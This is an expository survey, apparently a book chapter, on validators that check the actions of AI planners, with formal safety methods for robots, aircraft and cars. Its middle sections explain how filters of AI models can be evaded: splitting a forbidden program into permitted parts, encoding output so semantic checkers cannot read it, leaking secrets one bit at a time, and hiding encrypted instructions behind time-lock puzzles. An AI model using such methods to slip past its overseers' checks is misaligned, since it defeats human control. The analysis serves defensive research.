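A validator that blocks only emails with identity numbers has a miss rate of 40 percent and a false-block rate of 1 percent. If it also blocks remarks about health, the miss rate falls to 10 percent and the false-block rate rises to 20 percent. To reach a miss rate of 5 percent, it has to block half of the remaining emails at random, which raises the false-block rate to 60 percent, and to miss nothing it has to block every email.

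A larger model, or a committee of models, can't get below this frontier with the same information. Extra information, used well, can lower the frontier and never raises it. In the extreme case of the two transfers to Ana, the validator has the same information about the violation and the harmless request, so every likelihood ratio is 1 and roc(β) = 1 − β.

The theorem assumes fixed frequencies that don't depend on what the validator does, but they can change with the planner. If a new planner never writes identity numbers and discloses private matters only in ordinary prose, the 60 percent in the table falls to zero and the frontier gets much worse, even though the validator hasn't changed. The frontier is an exact limit for only one source of proposals and has to be recalculated for each new one.

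### How small miss rates add up

A miss rate applies to one step, and an agent may take dozens. Let H be the number of steps, q the chance that a proposal is a violation, and β the chance that the validator misses a violation. The chance that a given step lets a violation through is qβ. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one such failure is

*1 − (1 − qβ)^H.*

If a validator misses 5 percent of violations, the chance that it misses at least one over 20 steps is 64 percent if every step is a violation and about 10 percent if one step in ten is. To keep that risk at 5 percent when all 20 steps are violations, the validator could miss only about 0.26 percent of them.

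Besides a constant miss rate, Ray's formula assumes that violations occur independently, that the judge's errors are independent between steps, and that the validator applies the same rule each time. If the planner repeats one email 20 times and the judge always gives that email the same score, the judge will catch all 20 copies or none, and the risk stays at 5 percent. A planner that rewords the email after each block could do better or worse than the formula predicts, depending on what it learns from being blocked.

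### A certificate based on past violations

An operator rarely knows the frequencies that the frontier depends on. Ray's Theorem 4 uses conformal calibration, a statistical method that sets a threshold from examples without assuming any particular distribution. The operator collects n violating proposals and has the judge score each one for risk. If δ is the acceptable chance that an episode of H steps contains a miss, the operator computes

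*k = (n + 1)δ/H, rounded down,*

and sets the threshold at the kth smallest of the n scores. In use, the validator blocks every proposal that scores at or above the threshold.

Suppose the next violation comes from the same source as the examples, so that its score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all n + 1 scores. The validator misses it only if its score is among the k lowest, which has probability at most k/(n + 1) ≤ δ/H. Adding up the risk over H steps gives at most δ. Unlike the compounding formula, this sum doesn't require independence.

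The key assumption is exchangeability, meaning that the violations met in use could have traded places with the examples without changing the statistics. A new planner can break this assumption by violating the rule in a new way, so the operator would need fresh examples after each change of planner. Deliberate attacks also break it, and Ray gives a separate bound for them. The certificate's bound holds on average over possible sets of examples, so an operator with an unlucky set may face a risk higher than δ.

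With too few violating examples, the certificate holds only because the validator blocks every proposal, which makes it useless. For a risk of 5 percent over 20 steps, δ/H is 0.0025, and k reaches 1 only with at least 399 violating examples. With fewer, k is zero and no score is low enough to serve as the threshold, so the method blocks all proposals.

This happened in Ray's own test. He had 35 violations and used half of them at a time for calibration, so with a target of 5 percent for a single step, all 23 judges blocked everything. Across four targets, 24 of the 92 combinations of judge and target blocked everything. In another 42, the measured miss rate met the target, but the sample was too small to rule out a true rate above it. The remaining 26 met the target even with the margin of error included.

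More examples don't help much if the judge is poor. On a separate set of 60 labelled actions, with a 10 percent target, a 7-billion-parameter judge blocked 3 percent of harmless actions on average. A 3-billion-parameter judge blocked 58 percent, and a half-billion-parameter judge blocked all of them.

An operator who calibrates on whole episodes instead of single proposals does not have to divide the target by H. With a 5 percent target, 19 episodes could then be enough to avoid automatically blocking everything. But this requires whole episodes to be exchangeable, including how the planner behaves over many steps.

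### Why records without a validator can mislead

Ray proved that records of a planner working without a validator can't establish how well the validator would perform. An operator could replay the logs, mark what the validator would have blocked, and count the errors, but the logs don't show what the planner would do after a block.

His proof compares two systems that each run for at most two steps. The judge gives every proposal the same score, and the first proposal is a violation with probability q. If the validator allows the first proposal, the next one is harmless in both systems, so their logs without a validator look the same. If the validator blocks it, system A's next proposal is harmless, while system B's is a violation with probability p.

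An operator who wants no violations has to block the first proposal in both systems, because the score does not help distinguish harmful proposals from harmless ones. In A the validator can then allow the next proposal, so the expected number of harmless proposals it blocks is 1 − q. In B it must block again, so the expected number is (1 − q) + (1 − p). With p and q both one half, that is 0.5 for A and 1 for B. The operator cannot tell from the logs which system produced them, no matter how many logs they collect.

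Real planners do react to blocks, as Ray saw when a few attacks on his agent succeeded only with the judge in place. His Theorem 3 shows that an operator could calculate the best trade-off between safety and false blocks in such cases if they had a finite model of the task, including the probability of each next proposal after the validator allows or blocks one. The operator could then find the best validator by solving a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. That validator never needs to mix more than two fixed strategies.

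A two-step example shows how much the calculation can help. The first proposal gets a high score 40 percent of the time, and is then a violation with probability 0.8. Otherwise it gets a low score and is a violation with probability 0.2. Allowing it ends the episode, while blocking it leads to a second and final proposal. The second proposal's score is always the same, but it is a violation with probability 0.6 if the first score was high and 0.02 if it was low. To keep the total risk at 5 percent, a validator that also uses the first score when judging the second proposal blocks 0.551 harmless proposals per episode on average. One that uses only the current score and step blocks 0.863, and one that applies a single fixed rule to every score blocks 1.137.

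Getting the model is the hard part. Ray doesn't claim to know these probabilities for a real language-model agent. They describe how a particular planner responds to being blocked, so an operator who switches planners would have to estimate them again.

### Harm assembled from permitted parts

The frontier and the certificate both treat a violation as something that happens at one step. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) describes attacks in which every step is permitted and the harm comes from the combination. A user who wants a forbidden program asks for its components in separate conversations and then assembles them. The checker approves each component because it has innocent uses. It can apply its definition of a permitted answer perfectly and still fail to prevent the result.

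The attack works only if the user knows how the parts fit together and which requests will produce them, and if the parts supply something new. A model that prints single letters reveals nothing, because anyone who knows the order of the letters already has the text. Glukhov and colleagues think the practical risk needs assessing case by case, and they note that a tool that receives a model's outputs might combine permitted instructions into a forbidden result.

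A validator that remembers earlier proposals can stop some of these attacks. A running total enforces the payment cap because the rule limits the sum of the payments and every payment passes through the same validator. A longer memory doesn't help if the parts of an attack pass through different companies' validators, or if nobody has defined the combined result to be prevented. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) proves that defences that limit how much forbidden information a model's answers reveal in total inevitably make the model less useful.

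The 2023 paper also gives an impossibility result for judging text by its meaning. Suppose a model can encode its output with any reversible code, the recipient can decode it, and the checker doesn't know the code. Then any harmless-looking text could be a forbidden text in disguise. If the checker has to treat a disguised text like the original, it must either forbid everything or permit everything. Even two permitted outputs, such as booking 3 o'clock or booking 4 o'clock, are enough for an assistant to send a long secret one bit at a time.

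These assumptions describe a worst case. The paper acknowledges that language models make mistakes when they transform text, though access to a code interpreter makes the assumption of reliable transformation more realistic. The result also applies only to validators that judge what text means. A validator that blocks all email to unapproved recipients works whether or not the text is encoded.

Planners that write programs raise a related problem. Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, but predicting what a hostile program will do is hard in practice too. A validator doesn't have to predict it if the program runs in an isolated environment where each attempt to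 send, pay or delete reaches the validator as a separate proposal.

### Filters and hidden computation

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) use cryptography to argue that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. Their main theorem concerns filters that read prompts before the model does. It relies on time-lock puzzles, which take a known amount of time to solve, even with many computers working in parallel.

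A standard puzzle asks for the remainder when r^(2^t) is divided by n, where n is the product of two large primes. A solver has to start with r and square it t times in succession. The person who made the puzzle knows the two primes and can use them to shrink the exponent, so they get the answer quickly. Ball and colleagues build an attack on this difference:

1. The attacker makes a puzzle and uses its solution as a key to encrypt a harmful instruction.
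2. A program that writes innocent prompts normally picks its words partly at random. The attacker feeds it the puzzle and the encrypted instruction in place of the random numbers. Both look random, so the prompt looks like any other.
3. The model works back from the words to the numbers, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and follows it.

A filter that runs much faster than the model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it can't distinguish this prompt from an innocent one. The theorem assumes that such puzzles exist, that innocent prompts vary enough to hide the data, and that the filter is weaker than the model. Ball and colleagues defend the last assumption by asking why anyone with an equally strong and trustworthy filter would use the untrusted model. If the attacker and the model share a secret key, the result extends to much stronger filters.

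The theorem shows that some models defeat every such filter, and its proof uses a model built to look for hidden instructions. Ball and colleagues admit that the model is contrived, but point out that attackers have exploited weaknesses that cryptographers first thought artificial. The result matters less for a validator of actions. If a hidden instruction makes the planner propose a 600-dollar transfer, the payment cap will block it even if nobody detects the instruction.

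Their Theorem 4 applies more closely to validators because it concerns filters that read a model's outputs. For every model, they construct a second model with a similar running time, along with a definition of harm under which the second model's outputs are harmful. No efficient filter can distinguish these outputs from the original model's, even if the filter runs longer than the model. Neither the model nor the filter has access to the definition of harm while running.

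The construction hides a harmful message in the output behind a puzzle that takes exponentially longer to solve than the model takes to run. Under its definition of harm, the output is classified by the message that solving the puzzle reveals. Ball and colleagues interpret this definition as nature evaluating the output. But physical harm would require something in the world to recover the message, and the proof doesn't describe any process that could do so in a reasonable time. The proof does establish that no filter can work for every conceivable definition of harm, which is narrower than the paper's conclusion that safety can't come from filters external to the model.

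Ball and colleagues write that an output filter is trivial to construct if it is easy to determine whether an output is harmful. They set this case aside, but it is the one that matters most for a validator with precise rules.

### If the operator specified every forbidden effect

That concession supports a reply to the results in this section. A validator might not need to know why the planner proposed something, as long as the operator has specified every effect the planner must not cause. This is true of the payment cap and revocation, which the validator can enforce whatever the planner's motive.

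The transfer to Ana is a harder case, because it changes her bank balance the same way whether or not the user authorized it. The operator can add authority to the specification, for example by requiring the user to have named each recipient and amount. The validator then needs a record of what the user said, but it doesn't need to know the planner's motive. The reply holds if "effect" includes where a request came from and the validator has that information.

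Enforcing secrecy requires a larger concession, because no list of forbidden bookings distinguishes assistant C from assistants A and B. The operator has to either ban all bookings after the file is open or take control of the planner's inputs. With either measure, the operator doesn't need to know why the assistant booked 3 o'clock, but both also prevent some harmless work.

The reply is weakest where nobody can list the effects in advance. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that a company exclude clients with certain characteristics. An operator could forbid the use of those characteristics by name, but the plan might use postcodes or purchase histories that pick out the same people. How soon such a gap causes harm depends partly on whether the planner is looking for it, so evidence about the planner's aims would be useful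 if the operator could get any.

Glukhov and colleagues describe a literal version of complete specification, in which the provider approves a fixed set of inputs and outputs in advance and checks every possible combination of them. The model then works like a large lookup table. Even then, there could be too many combinations to check with reasonable effort.

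## Proofs for robots, aircraft and cars

An operator can define a collision in advance, so a validator for a moving machine doesn't need the planner's reasons for choosing a path. But machines can't stop instantly, so checking only the result of the next action, which is enough to enforce the payment cap, is not enough to prevent a collision. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before it reaches the edge. The car's next position may be safe even though braking from there could no longer keep it from going over. The validator has to intervene while the car can still avoid the fall.

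Several methods do this using the same argument. The machine starts in a safe state with a working fallback, such as a plan to brake to a stop. The validator then accepts a proposal only if the machine will still have a working fallback afterwards.

### The proof by induction

Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, give a clear version of the argument. They model the machine as a function that takes the current state, a command and a disturbance, such as a gust of wind, and returns the next state. A sequence of commands is permanently safe if the machine can carry it out, and then repeat the last command forever, without entering a forbidden state, whatever disturbances the model allows. The validator always keeps one such sequence in storage. At each step:

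1. The planner proposes a command.
2. A backup controller adds further commands to make a complete candidate sequence, for example "do what the planner wants for one second, then brake to a stop".
3. If the validator can show that the candidate is permanently safe, it stores the candidate in place of the old sequence. Otherwise it keeps the old one.
4. The machine executes the first command of the stored sequence, and the validator keeps the rest.

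If the sequence stored at the start is permanently safe, the machine never enters a forbidden state. The proof is by induction. At each step, the validator either keeps the stored sequence or replaces it with another permanently safe one, and the machine executes the first command. Permanent safety covers every disturbance in the model, so the remaining commands are permanently safe from whatever state the machine reaches. There is therefore a permanently safe sequence at every step. The proof assumes nothing about the planner or the backup controller.

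For a simple example, imagine a cart that must not cross a line. It moves at a whole number of metres per second and can change speed by at most 1 m/s each second. The fallback is to slow down by 1 m/s every second. The cart starts 12 metres from the line at 3 m/s, and the planner proposes a speed for each coming second:

| Distance to line | Proposed speed | Distance left after one second | Distance then needed to stop | Decision |
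|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 4 m/s | 8 m | 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 m | Accept |
| 8 m | 5 m/s | 3 m | 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 m | Reject, slow to 3 m/s |
| 5 m | 3 m/s | 2 m | 2 + 1 = 3 m | Reject, slow to 2 m/s |
| 3 m | 2 m/s | 1 m | 1 m | Accept |

A validator that checked only one second ahead would have accepted the 5 m/s in the second row, because the cart would still be 3 metres short of the line. In the next second the cart could slow only to 4 m/s, so it would cross the line.

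### Simplex, with and without a trusted backup

In Sha's Simplex architecture, a decision module determines when the trusted backup, called the baseline controller, takes over. Both belong to the trusted base, so engineers have to prove in advance that the baseline controller can recover from every state in which it might take over. Engineers can compute the module and the controller by a standard method if the machine's dynamics and safety limits are linear, but Mehmood and colleagues point out that no direct method exists for nonlinear systems.

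Their Black-Box Simplex architecture, which follows the four steps above, does not need a trusted backup controller. The validator checks every backup plan while the machine is running, so the backup controller can be a neural network and can make mistakes. If the backup controller produces a bad plan, crashes or takes too long, the machine continues with the stored sequence. These checks give the validator more to compute at each step.

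A poor backup controller makes the validator block more safe commands, but it doesn't cause collisions. Mehmood and colleagues prove that the planner keeps full control if its commands always leave a safe way out, the backup controller always finds one, and the validator always recognises it.

They tested the architecture on simulated F-16 aircraft that start evenly spaced on a circle and fly straight towards the opposite side. For the backup controller, they adapted neural networks based on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Most earlier analysis of that system had considered only two aircraft. The validator required a separation of 1,500 feet:

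| Number of aircraft | Closest approach with the original avoidance system | Closest approach with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, the original system was safe but forced much larger detours than necessary. The validator let the aircraft fly closer to their intended paths because it intervened only when the separation rule required it.

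These results show that the method can handle a complicated model, but they don't test whether the model describes real aircraft. For the F-16s, the validator simulated each plan, which is enough only if the model contains no uncertainty. With uncertainty, it has to compute every state the machine might reach. Mehmood and colleagues did this for seven simple robots in about 2 milliseconds on a laptop, but they called the same computation intractable for large nonlinear systems.

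The method also requires a fallback that stays safe indefinitely. A car can pull over and a drone can land. Fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air, so for the initial fallback Mehmood and colleagues had them all fly in clockwise circles that never meet.

### Shields computed in advance

If a machine has few enough states, a designer can work out all the safe actions before it starts. Alshiekh and colleagues call the resulting validator a shield. They compute it from a safety rule and an abstraction, which is a simplified, finite model of how the environment can respond to each action.

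The computation treats the problem as a game in which the environment tries to force a violation and the machine tries to avoid one. It begins with all the states that comply with the rule and removes any state from which the environment can force the machine out of the set. Removing one state can make others unsafe, so the computation repeats this step until there are no more states to remove. From each remaining state, the machine can avoid a violation forever. The shield allows only actions that are certain to lead to one of these states.

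Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a 100-litre water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second when the valve is open, and out at 0 to 1 litres per second. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds. The shield blocks the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres and push the level past the designers' limit of 99.

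The proof covers only environments that behave as the abstraction allows. If water actually flowed in at 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres could add 9 litres and overflow the tank. In the game, any behaviour outside the abstraction counts as a win for the machine, because the shield is not required to handle it. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield blocks an action only if it could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with both the abstraction and the events so far.

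A designer may know only rough probabilities for how the environment responds. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models this case with a range of possible transition probabilities and proves that a shield built from a finite abstraction of such a model keeps the probability of a violation at or below a chosen limit. The guarantee still holds for any planner, but it permits some violations.

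### Control barrier functions

Many machines have continuous positions and speeds, which a finite list of states describes only roughly. A control barrier function, h, assigns a number to each state x. The number is zero or positive inside the safe set and negative outside it. Suppose the state changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the command. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, require that in every state at least one available command satisfies

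*∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)),*

where α is a continuous, strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. The left side is the rate at which h changes. Far from the boundary, h is large and may fall quickly. At the boundary, h is zero and may not fall any further. Ames and colleagues prove that if the machine starts in the safe set and its commands vary smoothly enough, always satisfying the inequality, it stays there. Some earlier conditions didn't let h fall at all, which restricted machines even when they were far from danger.

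When a proposed command breaks the inequality, the validator replaces it. In *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026), the replacement is the closest available command that satisfies the inequality, which a computer can find by solving a quadratic program, a common type of optimisation problem.

Suppose a robot is approaching a line and the command u sets its speed directly. Let h be its distance d from the line, which changes at the rate −u. With α(h) = 0.5h, the inequality becomes u ≤ 0.5d. At 10 metres from the line, the robot may move at up to 5 m/s. At 4 metres, the limit is 2 m/s, so the validator reduces a proposed 3 m/s to 2 m/s. The robot slows as it approaches and never crosses the line.

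With this method, the designer proves in advance that every state has at least one permitted command, instead of storing a backup plan. This proof is difficult when brakes and motors have limits. A robot 4 metres from the line and moving at 4 m/s needs 8 metres to stop if it can brake at only 1 m/s², so a barrier function based on distance alone would be useless. In 2016, Ames and colleagues described the general design problem as open for systems whose commands are limited and affect position only after a delay.

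If the safety rule and the machine's limits conflict during operation, the quadratic program has no solution and the validator has no safe command to issue. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, provide tests that a designer can run beforehand to certify regions where this won't happen. The tests apply to linear systems, and the paper's examples include an aircraft.

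Disturbances weaken the result, but according to *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016), a disturbed system still stays within a relaxed version of the safe set. If the robot above drifts towards the line at 0.2 m/s on top of its commanded speed, it can end up as much as 0.4 metres past the line. An operator who knows the largest possible drift can move the line back far enough to compensate, but without such a bound, no margin is certain to be enough.

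### Checking a car's trajectory while it drives

For a car in traffic, much of the uncertainty comes from other road users. To account for it, reachability analysis computes, for each moment, a set that contains every position another vehicle could occupy. In *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, Althoff and Dolan (2014) count a plan as safe if the automated car never overlaps these sets. They demonstrated the method in test drives at Carnegie Mellon University. The guarantee holds for the uncertainties and behaviours they modelled.

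The sets grow as the validator predicts further ahead, and soon they cover the whole road. The validator therefore checks a short section of the planned trajectory followed by a fail-safe manoeuvre. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) explains the induction for this case. If the car can't find a new trajectory that passes the check, it carries out the fail-safe manoeuvre verified at the previous step.

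Gentler braking is more comfortable, but it causes the validator to reject more plans. Stopping from 20 m/s takes 10 seconds at a deceleration of 2 m/s² and 5 seconds at 4 m/s². A longer stop requires a longer prediction, which must cover more places where other vehicles could be. The 2018 paper uses 4 m/s² as a compromise.

*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* aims for "legal safety", which means that the automated car never causes an accident as long as other road users obey traffic rules. The condition is needed because no plan would pass verification if other drivers could do anything. The method is a layer on top of existing planners and supplies a fallback when a proposed trajectory fails verification. *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, by Pek, Koschi and Althoff, also accounts for uncertain measurements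 and disturbances acting on the car.

All this computation has to finish before the car needs a decision. Pek criticised earlier methods because they were too slow for planners that revise their plans 20 times a second or more, and often had no alternative plan for unsafe situations. To meet the deadline, the validator in Gruber and Althoff's *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles* starts with a crude model that gives a quick, conservative answer. If time remains, it refines the model and may then accept plans it would otherwise reject.

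*Towards Safe Autonomous Driving* (Moller, Neher and colleagues, 2025) describes a supervisor that treats the planner as a black box and raises an alarm if no valid trajectory arrives in time. Checking a trajectory on an automotive processor took 1.1 milliseconds on average and never more than about 1.2 in a sequence of 800. A desktop computer was faster on average but less predictable, with a worst case of 1.5 milliseconds. However, the supervisor checked only whether the car could physically follow the trajectory and how plausible it looked. The collision check and the fallback were unfinished, so the timings leave out what probably takes the most computation.

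### A language model as the driver

*SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) applies reachability analysis to a language model that makes driving decisions. The model receives a written description of the road, the car and nearby traffic. It returns a ranked list of actions, each pairing a change of speed with a choice of lane, such as "stop" and "stay in this lane".

The validator translates each pair into a logical formula and adds formalised traffic rules. It then computes the states the car could reach while obeying the formula and avoiding the predicted positions of other vehicles. If this set becomes empty at any step, the car has no compliant way to carry out the action, and the validator checks the next pair. The car can execute the first pair that passes, or a conventional trajectory planner can search for a path within the computed sets. If no pair passes, or the language model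 responds late or outputs an undefined action, the car follows a fail-safe trajectory.

The language model can therefore be wrong about vehicle dynamics without endangering anyone, as long as the later stages work. Lin and colleagues used both off-the-shelf and fine-tuned models, and the check does not depend on which model produced the list.

But passing the check doesn't prove that a safe path exists. Computing the car's exact reachable set is usually infeasible, so Lin and colleagues use a slightly larger set that contains it. If the larger set is empty, the action is impossible, but the larger set may contain states even when the exact one is empty, so the validator can pass an impossible action. Enlarging the predicted positions of other cars is cautious by comparison, since it can only make the validator reject more. A guarantee requires finding and verifying an actual trajectory, with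 a fail-safe plan for what follows. Lin and colleagues note that it also depends on accurate predictions of other traffic.

### How far behind the next car

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, take a simpler approach that avoids computing large sets. Their Responsibility-Sensitive Safety model, developed at the driving-technology company Mobileye, turns everyday ideas about careful driving into formulas. One formula gives the minimum distance between a car and the one ahead:

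*d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + ρa)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B),*

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes that the rear car accelerates by at most a during the response time and then brakes by at least b, while the front car brakes by at most B.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, or 72 km/h. The rear car has a response time of 0.5 seconds, accelerates at up to 2 m/s² and can brake at 4 m/s². The front car brakes at 8 m/s² at most.

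- During the response time, the rear car travels 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 10.25 metres and reaches 21 m/s.
- It then needs 21²/(2 × 4) = 55.125 metres to stop.
- The front car stops in 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres.

The rear car therefore needs a gap of 10.25 + 55.125 − 25 = 40.375 metres. If the gap becomes shorter than the formula requires, the rear car may accelerate by at most a during the response time, and must then brake by at least b until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following this rule never hits the car ahead, as long as the assumptions hold and the front car doesn't reverse. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) contains formal proofs for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars approaching each other, where both have to brake.

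Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that testing can't replace such a proof. A company would need about 30 billion miles of driving data to show that a system causes at most one fatal accident in a billion hours. It would have to collect that data again after any change to the planner, whereas a distance rule would stay the same.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim to ensure that the automated car doesn't cause accidents. Their rule doesn't guarantee that the car will never be in one, because a car surrounded by traffic on a motorway can't prevent all the others from hitting it. Whether the car causes an accident depends on which assumptions about other road users are reasonable.

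### What one wrong value does

The 40.375-metre distance is only as reliable as the values used to calculate it. The next table holds that gap fixed and changes one value at a time. In each row, the front car brakes as hard as it can, and the rear car accelerates throughout its response time before braking.

| Assumption that fails | Assumed | Actual | Gap needed | Speed of impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
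| Perception: distance to the front car | 40.4 m | 37.4 m | 40.4 m | 18 km/h |
| Other road users: braking of the front car | 8 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 45.4 m | 23 km/h |
| Disturbances: braking of the rear car on a wet road | 4 m/s² | 3 m/s² | 58.8 m | 38 km/h |
| Computation deadline: response time | 0.5 s | 1 s | 56.5 m | 41 km/h |

In all four cases the proof is still correct, and the validator follows its rule exactly. A late response causes the worst collision because the rear car travels further and keeps accelerating before it brakes.

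An engineer could choose more pessimistic values, but the required distance grows quickly. If the engineer assumed that the front car could stop instantly, the formula would require 65.4 metres, the same as for a stationary obstacle. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that normal traffic would be impossible if every car drove this way. They want regulators to set the values, because the values determine what each driver may assume about the others.

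Swapping the planner doesn't directly change any of these values, but it can bring the car into situations that test them more often. A planner that always drives close to the minimum distance relies on the assumed braking limits far more than one that keeps a larger gap. The guarantee is the same for both planners, but an accident is more likely with the first if an assumption fails.

### Checking that the world still fits the model

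ModelPlex, a method that Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer introduced in 2014, addresses these failures by testing the model while the machine runs. Engineers first prove that a mathematical model of the machine and its surroundings is safe. ModelPlex then derives runtime checks from that model and proves them correct.

One check tests whether the model allows the change between consecutive measurements. In the example above, the model limits the front car's braking to 8 m/s², so its speed can fall by no more than 0.8 m/s in a tenth of a second. If the sensors record a fall of 1 m/s in that time, the car's behavior no longer fits the model. Another check tests whether the verified model permits the controller's chosen command, which is what a runtime validator does. A third tests whether limited deviations from the model could make the machine unsafe before the next measurement.

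An alarm can help even though the original proof no longer applies. Suppose the front car brakes at 10 m/s² and the rear car detects this after a tenth of a second. If the rear car has held its speed at 20 m/s and immediately brakes at 4 m/s², it travels 2 metres before braking and 50 metres while stopping. The front car stops 60.4 metres ahead of the rear car's starting point, leaving about 8 metres between them. The alarm comes in time only because the rear car braked sooner and accelerated less than the distance formula allows for.

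Such a check also can't detect a false assumption until something violates it. The front car may have much stronger brakes than the model allows, but the check can't detect this until the car brakes that hard. Real sensors are also noisy, so the check needs some tolerance, and small departures from the model go unnoticed.

### From machines to AI in general

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose extending this scheme to AI systems of all kinds. In their proposal, a world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, and a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces an auditable proof that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model. The car validators above have the same three parts, with equations of motion as the world model and "no collisions" as the specification.

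Andrew Dickson objected in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that nobody has an adequate world model for most of what a general AI system might do. He argued that proofs about AI in the physical world can at best cover rough approximations of its behaviour over short periods. A few variables describe two cars on a straight road fairly well, but predicting the effects of an email would require a model of its reader and of everyone the reader might then talk to.

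Defenders of the approach can reply that a world model has to include everything that could happen, but doesn't have to predict what will. The distance formula, for example, covers every braking choice the front car could make, up to a limit, so it doesn't need to predict when that car will brake. A guarantee can also bound the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out. If the world departs from the model, a check like those in ModelPlex can trigger a fallback.

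This reply works for cars because they can still drive under even a very cautious model. A car that assumes the one ahead can stop instantly just has to keep 65 metres away instead of 40. A model broad enough to include every possible reaction to an email would include some terrible ones for almost any text, so the validator would have to block nearly every email. A car can also usually fall back on braking to a stop. A fallback is harder to find for an assistant, which can't take back a secret once someone has read it.

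The approach therefore looks most promising for systems with well-understood dynamics and a safe state to return to. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) adopted the idea in its Safeguarded AI programme, which began in 2024 under Dalrymple with £59 million in funding. The original plan combined tools for writing world models and checking proofs, AI systems that could use those tools, and trials in areas such as energy networks. An energy network is far more complicated than two cars on a road. But engineers already have equations for how electricity flows through it and limits that operators must not exceed, whereas no comparable equations exist for the effects of an assistant's emails.

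## Machine-checked validators, and whether their rules say what was meant

Without such equations, the operator of an assistant has to write rules about the actions themselves, in a language that a program can check. Software that verifies mathematical proofs can now rule out many mistakes in the program that enforces those rules. It helps much less when the rules don't express what the operator wanted.

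### Ways to write a rule

The simplest rules apply to one proposal at a time. An allow-list names what the planner may use, such as the approved addresses for private data. A typed limit restricts a call's arguments, for example by requiring a transfer to be a positive amount in US dollars, no larger than 500. If the validator accepted a transfer of −300 dollars, Ana's running total would fall by 300 and leave room for another 300 in real payments. If it ignored the currency, it would count 500 pounds as 500 dollars.

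An operator with many rules can write them in an access-control language. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, developed an open-source one called Cedar and applies it to the tool calls that agents send through its gateway. As InfoQ (2026) explains, Cedar evaluates each request on its own, so the same request always gets the same answer. This makes policies easier to audit, but Cedar can't describe a sequence of actions. It can limit a single transfer to $500, but to limit a day's total, the operator needs another program that keeps the total and adds it to each request. That program becomes part of the trusted base. A newer AWS language, Dogwood, extends Cedar with temporal clauses, which can refer to earlier events.

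### The cap and the revocation rule in two notations

Temporal logic is a notation for statements about the order of events. In it, the revocation rule becomes

*□(send → ¬◆revoke)*

□ means "at every step", → means "only if", ¬ means "not", and ◆ means "at some step up to now". The formula therefore means that at every step, the assistant may send only if the user has not revoked access up to that point.

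This formula blocks email forever, even if the user later restores access. An operator who wants restored access to count would write

*□(send → (¬revoke S grant))*

where S means "since". Now the assistant may send if the user has granted access at some point and has not revoked it since. The ordinary sentence "it sends nothing after the user revokes access" fits both formulas, so whoever translates it has to choose.

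The payment cap becomes

*□(pay(r, v) → total(r) + v ≤ 500)*

where pay(r, v) is a transfer of v dollars to recipient r, and total(r) is the sum of that day's earlier transfers to r. Basic temporal logic handles only statements that are true or false, so this rule needs a version that can also add.

The Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL, describes actions by what they require and what they change. In its simplest form, which Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Planetarium*, set out, a state s is the set of facts that are currently true. Each action a has a set of preconditions, pre(a), which must all be in s before the action can happen. It also has a set of facts that it makes true, add(a), and a set that it makes false, del(a). Carrying out the action changes the state to

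*(s − del(a)) ∪ add(a)*

where − removes facts from the set and ∪ puts facts in. The revocation rule then needs a single fact, "access":

| Action | pre | add | del |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant sends an email | access | none | none |
| The user revokes access | none | none | access |
| The user restores access | none | access | none |

If the assistant starts in the state {access} and the user revokes access, the state becomes empty. The next proposal to send then fails because its precondition is missing.

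To express the cap, the operator needs an extension of PDDL that supports numbers. The transfer action gets the precondition total(r) + v ≤ 500 and an effect that increases total(r) by v.

The choice of notation affects which mistakes are likely. A temporal formula refers to past events directly. PDDL represents the past only through the current facts and totals, so every relevant action has to list its effects on them. If someone adds a card-payment action and forgets that it should increase total(r), the validator will not count card payments toward the cap.

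### Plan validators with a proof of correctness

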